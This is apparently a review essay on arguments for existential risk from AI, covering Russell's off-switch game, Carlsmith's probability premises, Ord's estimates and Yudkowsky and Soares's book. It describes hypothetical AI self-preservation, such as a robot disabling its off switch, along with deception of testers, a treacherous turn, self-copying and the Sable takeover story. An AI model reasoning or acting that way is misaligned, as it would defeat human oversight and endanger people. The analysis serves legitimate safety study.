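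A self-driving car illustrates the problem. If the passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible, the car does 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds a condition that it obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic. With enough further conditions, it drives roughly like a skilled driver in a bit of a hurry. Engineers can find these conditions by trial and error because they have simulators and test drivers, and because one bad car does only local damage.

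Russell argues that people would have no such chance to rehearse with a superintelligent system that acts on the whole world. If they asked it to cure cancer quickly, it might give tumours to everyone alive to run more trials at once. If they asked it to make the oceans less acidic, it might use up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

A wrong objective therefore becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. Owners can switch off a weak machine, correct its objective and try again, but a strong one affects more of the world, finds solutions that nobody thought to forbid, and has a reason to stop its owners from interfering. Russell's example of instrumental convergence with an ordinary goal is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as he puts it, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it the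 goal of surviving.

Russell also drew a comparison he called the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only because humans allow it. People might end up in the same position beside more intelligent machines. Russell thought that if this unease were all we had to go on, the only plausible response would be to ban general-purpose AI. He disliked that idea and doubted it would work, since human-level AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars and much of the research is mathematics on whiteboards. He found the King Midas problem more useful because it described a mistake that engineers could stop making.

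Russell presents social media as a case where the damage has already happened. He argues that algorithms that maximize clicks learn to change users' preferences to make the users more predictable. He lists "the resurgence of fascism" among the consequences, which weakens his diagnosis because that claim is far bigger than his argument needs and much harder to establish.

Russell himself admits the other weak spot, which is that researchers have no clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a purpose. People naturally say that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has the purpose of winning. But it plays more or less at random once it calculates that it is bound to lose, and a machine whose only purpose was to give its opponent an exciting game might behave the same way. A machine with a fixed objective is thus an idealization, and Russell's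 warning applies to a real system only to the extent that the system resembles one.

### Three principles and a game

Russell proposes three principles for designers to follow:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about. If you watched two films, each showing in full a life you might lead, your preference would be the life you would choose. The machine predicts these preferences without adopting them. A household robot that works for vegetarians learns not to cook meat for them, but it will still cook meat for the neighbours who borrow it. The machine also need not pick up people's vices. If it watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's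 education, it learns that he badly wants them educated.

The mathematical version of this is an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell co-wrote, defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the state of the world, what both players do, and θ, a set of numbers that describes what the human wants and that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act.

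Both players want the same outcome, so the human has a reason to teach the robot. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve larger versions of the game, which had been impractical to solve because the computation grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. In their solutions, the human did teach, and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

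Teaching matters because a robot that only watches someone act normally may not learn their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for two possible goals. Suppose an action is the single best choice under goal A but one of two equally good choices under goal B. A robot that starts with even odds and sees a perfectly rational person take that action can raise its probability for goal A only to two-thirds. The action fits both goals, so the robot would stay uncertain however rational the person was.

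### The off-switch example

Russell's best-known argument for uncertainty concerns a robot assistant, Robbie, who can book an expensive hotel for his owner, Harriet. Robbie doesn't know how much she will like it. He considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely, where a negative number means that she would be better off without the booking. He has three options:

- He can book the hotel at once, which is worth +10 on average.
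- He can switch himself off, which is worth 0.
- He can tell Harriet his plan and wait, leaving her free to switch him off.

If Harriet knows what she wants, she will stop Robbie whenever the booking has a negative value. This has a probability of 0.4, and the result is then 0. Otherwise the value lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than the 10 that Robbie expects from acting at once. The difference of 8 is the expected loss that Harriet's veto prevents: a 40 percent chance of a booking worth −20 on average. Robbie therefore gains by leaving the switch alone, even without a rule telling him to.

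Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, had already proved the general result, with Russell as a co-author. If the human is rational and the robot sees some chance that its action is good and some chance that it is bad, waiting is always the robot's best option. Its gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities:

*gain = min { P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }*

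Here U is the action's value to the human, P is probability and E is the average. In the hotel example the two quantities are 18 and 8, so the gain is 8.

### What happens when people make mistakes

The proof assumes that Harriet never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that this was unrealistic, and gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. They showed that when Harriet can err, the robot should wait for her decision only if what it learns from her choice outweighs what it would lose if she vetoed at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error.

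The amount of human error the robot will tolerate depends on how confident it already is. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) reworked the hotel example with a robot that considers every value from −10 to +90 equally likely and a human who answers wrongly with a fixed probability. The table adds the error limit for Russell's original robot and the figures for an even more confident one.

| Values the robot considers possible | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting if the human never errs | Gain from waiting | Human error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
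|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | About 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | About 1.2% |
| −1 to +99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | About 0.01% |

Russell's Robbie would still defer to Harriet if she were wrong three times in ten. The most confident robot in the table would overrule anyone who erred more than about once in ten thousand times. A robot also has less reason to defer if interrupting Harriet burdens her. If each question left her one unit worse off, the robot in the middle row would stop asking even if she never made a mistake.

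Russell accepts these consequences. He thinks a robot should ignore a naughty two-year-old who wants to switch it off on the motorway, and should not pester its owner about things it is nearly sure of. That is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. But Neth points out that the designers made the robot uncertain because they could not write down the right objective, and that they now have to write down the right prior, which is presumably just as hard.

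### What happens when the prior is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), Russell and three colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With an ordinary human, a robot that works out what she wants does better by sometimes disobeying. They also examined a robot with a faulty picture of what people care about.

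In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of what the human cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. When the model included irrelevant factors, the robot erred towards obedience, which was much safer. They suggested a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can make sense of them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. They concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience for the time being.

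Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave an example of an ordinary programming mistake in which one machine in ten has a plus sign where its reward function should have a minus. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) In half of those cases, the mistake makes a disastrous action look excellent, and the human loses 50. This happens 5 percent of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95 percent of cases cannot make up that loss because no outcome is worth more than 2.

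Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine is certain that its plan is good and has no incentive to obey. If the programmers force it to shut down on command, the human can average +0.9, but only if the machine cannot get around the switch. Carey also found that the trial period can fail, because a robot that cannot tell two of its own actions apart would pass the test and then carry out the wrong one. He recommended a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly and that would work even if the rest of the system was badly wrong.

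Carey built the mistake into his example, so the example does not show how often such mistakes would happen. But people want an off switch for cases when something else has failed, and the guarantee in *The Off-Switch Game* does not hold in those cases.

*Human Compatible* warns that a robot cannot learn a human preference it has already ruled out. Suppose Robbie, a robot, is certain that Harriet, a human, values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents. If she values it at 12 cents, Robbie will eventually become sure that the answer is 25. If nobody has told Robbie that people might care about the colour of the sky, it may turn the sky orange to improve the climate slightly. Russell advises never ruling out any logically possible preference, but he knew of no working robot that could do this.

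The theorem still refutes the idea that any machine clever enough to pursue a goal must resist being switched off, but it doesn't show how to build a machine that is sure to allow it. Neth describes a dilemma: strong assumptions make it possible to prove a machine safe but may not fit real machines, while little can be proved from weaker assumptions that fit more machines. He adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these proofs.

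A machine's actions also affect people other than its user. Russell imagines Harriet double-booked for an anniversary dinner and a meeting with the secretary-general, so her loyal robot, Robbie, secretly delays the secretary-general's plane. Machines would have to weigh everybody's preferences, and Russell wrote that work on this had "barely started".

### Russell's answers to the sceptics

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article based on the book, Russell complained that researchers had put great effort into "various forms of denial". His answers to these denials vary in quality.

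Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, argued that the danger is too far off to worry about, comparing the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. His answer holds, because when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. But the comparison makes the case look easier than it is, since astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and nobody can predict the arrival of superintelligence that way.

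Some people object that we can switch a dangerous machine off. Russell answered that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that, and that people could no more "just switch it off" than beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. That is a good reply if the machine is already superintelligent, has a fixed objective and can protect itself. It barely addresses weaker systems or how people would know when they could no longer switch a system off.

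Russell, like Bostrom, rejected the idea that intelligence brings good values. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that understanding the problems would not make the program care about them. He relied on the orthogonality thesis and on David Hume's argument that no one can work out what to want from facts alone. He pointed out that improving a self-driving car does not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

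As in Bostrom's book, the thesis refutes the claim that intelligence *must* bring good values, but not the claim that machines learning from people will *usually* pick up some of their values. Two reviewers questioned the thesis in October 2019. David Leslie wrote in *Nature* that he could hardly see any intelligence in a machine that would suffocate humanity to save the oceans, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and values. They may have meant more by "intelligence" than Russell, who defines it as only the ability to achieve objectives. Russell partly agreed with the sceptics. He found "useful clues" in what Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker had written, because people do notice when they are upsetting others and usually try to stop, and he wanted machines to do the same.

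LeCun and Pinker also argued that machines would have no urge to survive or dominate unless somebody built it in. Russell answered with the coffee robot, and his answer works for machines that resemble the standard model. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, held that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people but have gained little from this advantage. His reply seems decisive, because a machine does not have to be better at everything to be dangerous.

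Russell was less convincing about whether superhuman AI is possible. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Eminent experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, as this story shows, but that doesn't mean the experts who doubted superhuman AI were wrong.

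### How his claim differs from Bostrom's

Russell's claim is about as strong as Bostrom's "plausible default", but it depends on engineers keeping to the standard model. He wrote that success in AI "in its current form" could "well be catastrophic", and called the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable". Like Bostrom, he gave no probability. Readers who cite Russell for the view that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity leave out the half of his book that explains how to avoid it.

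Russell named no date either, but he thought success "quite unlikely" within the next few years and said that several breakthroughs had to come first. He relied much less than Bostrom on a sudden takeoff. He considered an intelligence explosion plausible but unproven, and noted that improvements might instead become harder to find. A wrong objective could do great harm in either case, so the criticisms of Bostrom's takeoff formula weaken Russell's argument much less.

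Like Russell's approach, Bostrom's indirect normativity leaves the machine to work out what people want. Russell developed this into a research programme with definitions and theorems, and added that the machine should never be quite sure it is right. He was also more hopeful that companies would cooperate, since customers would prefer machines that defer to them. He suggested that one household robot cooking the family cat for dinner could put the whole industry out of business. That risk would give companies a strong incentive to prevent visible failures, but it would do less to prevent Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until it is powerful enough not to need to.

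At a workshop in 2018, Russell considered what he would do if superintelligence were certain to arrive within ten years. He said he would persuade developers to hold off on machines that act in the world and instead build an "oracle" that only answers questions, while researchers worked on proving it safe.

### Russell in 2025 and 2026

Russell has since looked more to governments. In 2019 he wrote of a ban on general-purpose AI research, "I recoil at this prospect". In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. He described this as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he told the news agency AFP that AI companies were in an arms race that risked human extinction,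 and that governments were neglecting their duty by allowing it.

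## What do the other works cited from 2017 to 2024 contribute?

The other works cited from 2017 to 2024 fill some of the gaps that Bostrom and Russell left, since neither put a probability on catastrophe and both argued mostly from machines that nobody had built. Ord estimated a probability, Carlsmith set out the argument as a chain of premises that critics can dispute one at a time, and the writer Brian Christian collected examples of real failures. Hendrycks and Bengio widened the subject to include dangers that don't require superintelligence. None of these writers had seen a machine take control, so their probabilities are educated guesses, and each reflects its author's view when they made it.

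### Twelve futures

Max Tegmark wrote *Life 3.0* (2017) for readers with no background in AI. He divides life into three stages, and the title refers to the third. In the first, bacteria get both their bodies and their behaviour from evolution. In the second, people can redesign their behaviour by learning but can hardly redesign their bodies. In the third, a machine could redesign both. Like Bostrom, Tegmark thought the danger lay in misaligned goals.

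Tegmark's main addition was a range of twelve outcomes, some of them pleasant. In one, a "protector god" steps in only to prevent disasters. In another, a benevolent dictator keeps everyone safe and runs everything. People might keep an "enslaved god" locked up and live off its inventions, or the machine might keep a few people as a zookeeper keeps animals. Humanity dies out in three of the twelve, but the machine gets rid of people for being a nuisance only in the one he called "conquerors".

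Many readers would dislike some of the futures in *Life 3.0* in which everybody survives, and Tegmark invited them to say online which they preferred. Bostrom and Russell mostly asked how to make a machine do what people want. Tegmark showed that even if that problem is solved, people may want incompatible things. He did not rank his futures by likelihood, so the book supports the claim that superintelligence *could* be catastrophic but does not help estimate how likely that is. Tegmark has since turned to campaigning. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, organised the October 2025 statement against superintelligence that Russell signed.

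### Failures in real systems

For *The Alignment Problem* (2020), Christian interviewed machine-learning researchers about systems that had learned the wrong thing. In one case, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, expecting it to win races. It circled, collecting points, and never finished the race.

Another case comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthmatics in the records had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger.

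These are small, real examples of Russell's King Midas problem. Christian also treated biased risk scores in American courts as part of the same problem, which gives readers who care only about present harms a reason to care about alignment too.

*The Alignment Problem* is good evidence that designers often specify the wrong objective, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The boat going in circles, one of Christian's cases, harms nobody. The same boat race appears in Brookings' commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), which accepts that such failures are real but adds that narrow systems can do only limited damage. To argue from Christian's cases that catastrophe is likely, one also has to argue that far more capable systems would make the same mistakes and that nobody would catch them in time.

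### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. His total for all risks was 1 in 6, so AI accounted for more than half of it.

Ord explained the AI figure in an interview with a careers-advice charity, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He saw about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that they would then lose control of their future:

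*0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1*

Ord based the 50 percent on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys, in which AI experts and the public gave similar answers. He based the 20 percent largely on the views of researchers trying to align AI, who were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. This is weak support, because people who choose to work on alignment probably thought it was hard before they started, and their pessimism is an opinion about machines that did not yet exist.

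Ord acknowledged in the book that everyone agrees the evidence and arguments are "far from watertight", and that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3 to 30 percent. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who put the risk at 2 percent did not disagree with him much, and that both should act in much the same way. This is a fair reason to take precautions, but it also means that nobody can use Ord's 10 percent to prove that 2 percent is wrong.

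The figure is often mistaken for the chance that AI kills everyone. Ord said in the same interview, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He thought a machine that had gone badly wrong might well keep people alive, since they could be the most interesting thing within its reach. But people would no longer decide their own future, and he counted that as an existential catastrophe. The category is still vague. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, objected that Ord never explicitly states what he means by "unaligned AI".

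Ord also told a plainer story than Bostrom's about how a machine might gain power. Hitler and Stalin each started with the power of one person and came to control a large share of the world's military strength, mostly by getting other people to act for them. An AI system could copy itself onto millions of poorly protected computers, then pay, threaten or persuade people to help it, and build something like a huge criminal underworld. Each step uses an ability that humans already have. Because the story doesn't require robots or a leap to godlike intelligence, much of the criticism of Bostrom's fast takeoff doesn't apply to it.

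Ord has revisited his estimate without replacing it. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that none of his numbers had "moved that far". He thought language models had made the picture for AI more mixed, because they were not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals) and the classic scenario from his book did not directly apply to them. By November 2025, in the podcast episode *Toby Ord - Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he considered the risk "less speculative" than when he wrote the book and regretted that new training methods were turning language models back into something like agents.

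In July 2026 he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, and that he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. If he still saw a one-in-five chance of losing control, a date that early would push the total above 1 in 10, but he may have revised the one-in-five figure too.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Ord's single figure of 20 percent covered nearly every contentious question. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) addressed those questions separately. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, considered AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain by having power over people.

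Carlsmith then gave six premises about what would happen by 2070 and assigned each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
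| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In full, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith was least confident about whether safe systems would be much harder to build and whether people would fail to contain the dangerous ones. He expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and noted that a machine would deceive its testers only if it had particular incentives to do so. On containment, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human power. He thought frightening incidents could lead to recalls, laws and treaties, just as nuclear accidents had led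 some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from the incidents, or careful developers might lose business to careless ones.

A small change in these two premises moves the answer a long way. The table keeps Carlsmith's other four figures.

| Chance that safe systems are much harder to build | Chance that the problem grows to disempower humanity | Result |
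|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.3% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 57% | 57% | 10.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 15.7% |

Someone could move from the top row to the bottom without changing their mind about how soon AI will advance or how much people will want it. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for all the premises, his results ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent "depending on my mood".

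In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, so writers who still quote 5 percent as his view are using a figure he gave up more than four years ago. AI progress alone could account for a rise of that size, since treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his 2021 figures for the rest gives 9.9 percent. In November 2025 he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

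Carlsmith's argument improves on Bostrom's because it does not require a sudden takeoff or a single winner. Many systems could gain power over years, and people could see it happening and still fail to stop it. His argument is also easier to test, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its own claims onto his premises so that readers can see which premise a piece of evidence bears on. Carlsmith adopts Ord's definition of existential risk, the loss of humanity's long-term potential, and treats extinction as one of several ways people could lose power. People who cite him for extinction therefore go too far. Swoboda and colleagues wrongly write that he does not define existential risk and has extinction in view as the final outcome.

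### Why multiplying can mislead

Six numbers multiplied together look more exact than one guess, but the method can go wrong in both directions.

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the risk look too small. People rarely call anything 99 percent certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. Twelve premises at 90 percent each give only 28 percent. People also forget to estimate each premise as if the earlier ones were true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has turned out to be hard and governments have failed once, so another failure is more likely than it seems today. Disaster might also happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore called his product a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe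 he was studying, and thought he might need to add a percentage point or two.

Nate Soares, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, objected to how its argument is structured. Carlsmith asks how many things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could just as well ask how many must go right to avoid one. If safety depends on three separate successes, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of failure is 49 percent. The main disagreement is about which description fits, and it can't be resolved by calculation.

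The opposite mistake is to use too few premises, which can combine several doubtful steps into one number and make the risk look too large. Ord's 20 percent may be an example. Taking Carlsmith's first premise as given and multiplying the probabilities of the other five gives about 8 percent, less than half of Ord's figure. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since Ord looked a century ahead and used a different threshold for the machines, but the gap suggests that the number of steps can make a large difference to the result.

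Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, giving them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak confirmation, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent, and he himself doubted that this version did much to remove the bias. He also worried more broadly that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that the people he discussed the subject with were mostly already concerned about it.

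### Misuse, races and accidents

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, which Carlsmith explicitly left out. It uses stories and pictures to reach a wide audience, and sorts the dangers by cause.

| Category | Source of the danger | Examples | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People who intend harm | Bioterrorism, propaganda, mass surveillance | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
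| AI race | Competition between companies or states | Automated warfare, neglect of safety, dependence on AI | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organizational risks | Accidents inside the bodies that build and use AI | Leaked or stolen models, suppressed warnings | Audits, several layers of defence, stronger information security |
| Rogue AIs | The AI systems themselves | Flawed objectives, drifting goals, power-seeking, deception | Research on how to keep AI under control |

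Only the last category is Bostrom's and Russell's subject. The others could cause enormous damage without superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues could draw on actual events to illustrate them. They describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including some already known to be deadly. Somebody would still have to make and spread the chemicals, but the experiment shows that a small change can make a useful tool dangerous, even if the tool has no plan or purpose of its own.

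The historical example given for AI races is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine had agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. The examples for accidents are Chernobyl and the *Challenger* space shuttle. These comparisons establish that organisations fail with dangerous technology and that rivalry makes failure worse, but not that an AI accident could end humanity.

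Hendrycks and colleagues catalogue what could go wrong with AI, and they say that some of their scenarios are more likely than others and that some are mutually exclusive. Their paper is therefore better evidence that a danger is conceivable than that it is probable. They call the risks "serious but not insurmountable". Hendrycks has since concentrated on AI races. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project aimed at AI dominance, to deter one another from attempting it.

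Readers can't see these differences from a citation alone. Anyone who cites Hendrycks for the claim that superintelligence might destroy humanity is citing a paper mostly about other dangers. Swoboda and colleagues make the opposite mistake when they cite Carlsmith, among others, for routes to extinction that include misuse, which he had excluded. The differences matter because one argument can be wrong while another is right. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible still has to answer the worry about bioterrorism, and an AI-assisted attack would be little evidence that machines seek power.

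### The claim in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors include the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It gives the reasons missing from the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Bengio and Hinton had signed a year earlier, and proposes a programme.

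The article covers social injustice, mass manipulation, terrorism and automated warfare before loss of control. It adds a route to losing control that Bostrom had said little about, in which people hand influence to AI systems without the systems having to plot for it. Companies, governments and armies that insist on checking every AI decision may lose to rivals that don't, until AI systems fill critical roles that people can't easily take back. The worst outcome the article names is "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", and it says only that unchecked progress "could" end there. It gives no probability and acknowledges a lack of consensus about how such risks arise.

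Their demands are more specific than their forecast. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted developers to prove that their plans kept the risk acceptable, as aircraft makers must. They also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the most capable systems.

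Publication in *Science* made the claim much more respectable to cite, but the article appeared in the journal's policy section and reports no new experiment. It is good evidence that eminent researchers considered loss of control a serious possibility. Its account of how this could happen relies largely on the same arguments as the books.

Bengio went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), written with other researchers. They argued that an unlikely disaster can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough. They wrote that opinions vary on the probability of losing control of AI, but that the harm could extend to human extinction. They proposed building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it, much like the question-answering oracle that Russell described in *Human Compatible*.

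## What do If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and AI 2027 claim, and how have critics answered?

Bostrom and Russell both thought that superintelligence could end in catastrophe, but neither gave a date. Two works from 2025 made stronger claims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with today's methods would kill everyone. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a dated story in which an AI company has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. People often cite the two together, but Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain about the outcome and give no date, while *AI 2027* has two endings, and humanity survives one of them.

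### From "could" to "would"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Bostrom's 2014 book was more tentative and saw "the outlines of an argument for fearing" a catastrophe. Its subtitle was *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, while the American edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The British edition has a milder subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*.

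| Work | Outcome | When superintelligence arrives | How sure the authors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" | Somewhat likely this century | They give no probability |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Everyone dies, if anyone builds it with current methods | No date | Nearly certain |
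| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* (2025) | Extinction in 2030 in one ending, rule by a small elite in the other | By the end of 2027 | They call the scenario a best guess and expected a somewhat later date |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional claim. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that everyone will die, because they think people can still refuse to build superintelligence. Their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had put the same view more cautiously in December 2024. It wrote that with the field's present methods "the expected outcome is human extinction", and called it "very likely" that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who had said he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that he thought the risk was above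 50 percent. Hinton's lower figure implies that humanity will probably survive.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Bostrom's 2014 book packaged arguments that Yudkowsky and others had been making for years. In 2025 the general public got those arguments from Yudkowsky himself, without Bostrom's qualifiers, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The change in wording between 2014 and 2025 therefore does not mean that one group of people became more frightened. Goertzel calls the 2025 book's thesis "extremely incorrect".

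### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. To build a language model, engineers start with hundreds of billions or even trillions of random numbers, called weights. A training program gives the model some text, has it predict the next word, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the right word more likely. It adjusts all the weights accordingly. After many repetitions with more text, the model can write and solve problems, but its makers cannot tell from the weights why it does what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe modern AI as grown, not crafted. If a model misbehaves, its makers can train it further or change its instructions, but they can't find a faulty line of code, because nobody wrote its abilities as code.

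Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training gives an AI goals, but the wrong ones. An AI that keeps trying gets further on hard tasks than one that gives up, so training favours persistence. But training rewards only behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. Their main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people ended up liking sweet food and sex. Once they were clever enough, people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which satisfy those desires without the energy or offspring they were selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would surprise its makers in the same way, and that its goals are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values.

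Yudkowsky and Soares improve on Bostrom in one respect, by giving a reason to expect bad goals from machines that learn. Bostrom's reason applied mainly to machines whose goals people program by hand.

Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that people would lose a conflict with a machine that was better than humans at everything. Similarly, someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can be confident of losing. They think the machine could threaten people without hating them, because by instrumental convergence it would seek energy and materials for its own purposes, and people need those to live.

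Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers couldn't learn from their mistakes as they usually do. Engineers can test their methods on weak systems, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building space probes, which engineers can't repair after launch, and nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than operators can react. They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, however good their intentions.

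### The story of Sable and the proposed ban

In the middle of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about one way it might happen. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable realises that it could do better with more freedom and resources, hides this from Galvanic, and gets copies of itself onto other computers. It makes money, persuades people to work for it and eventually releases an engineered virus that leaves many survivors with cancer. People need AI to find treatments, so they give Sable more and more computing power, until it becomes a superintelligence and uses up the Earth.

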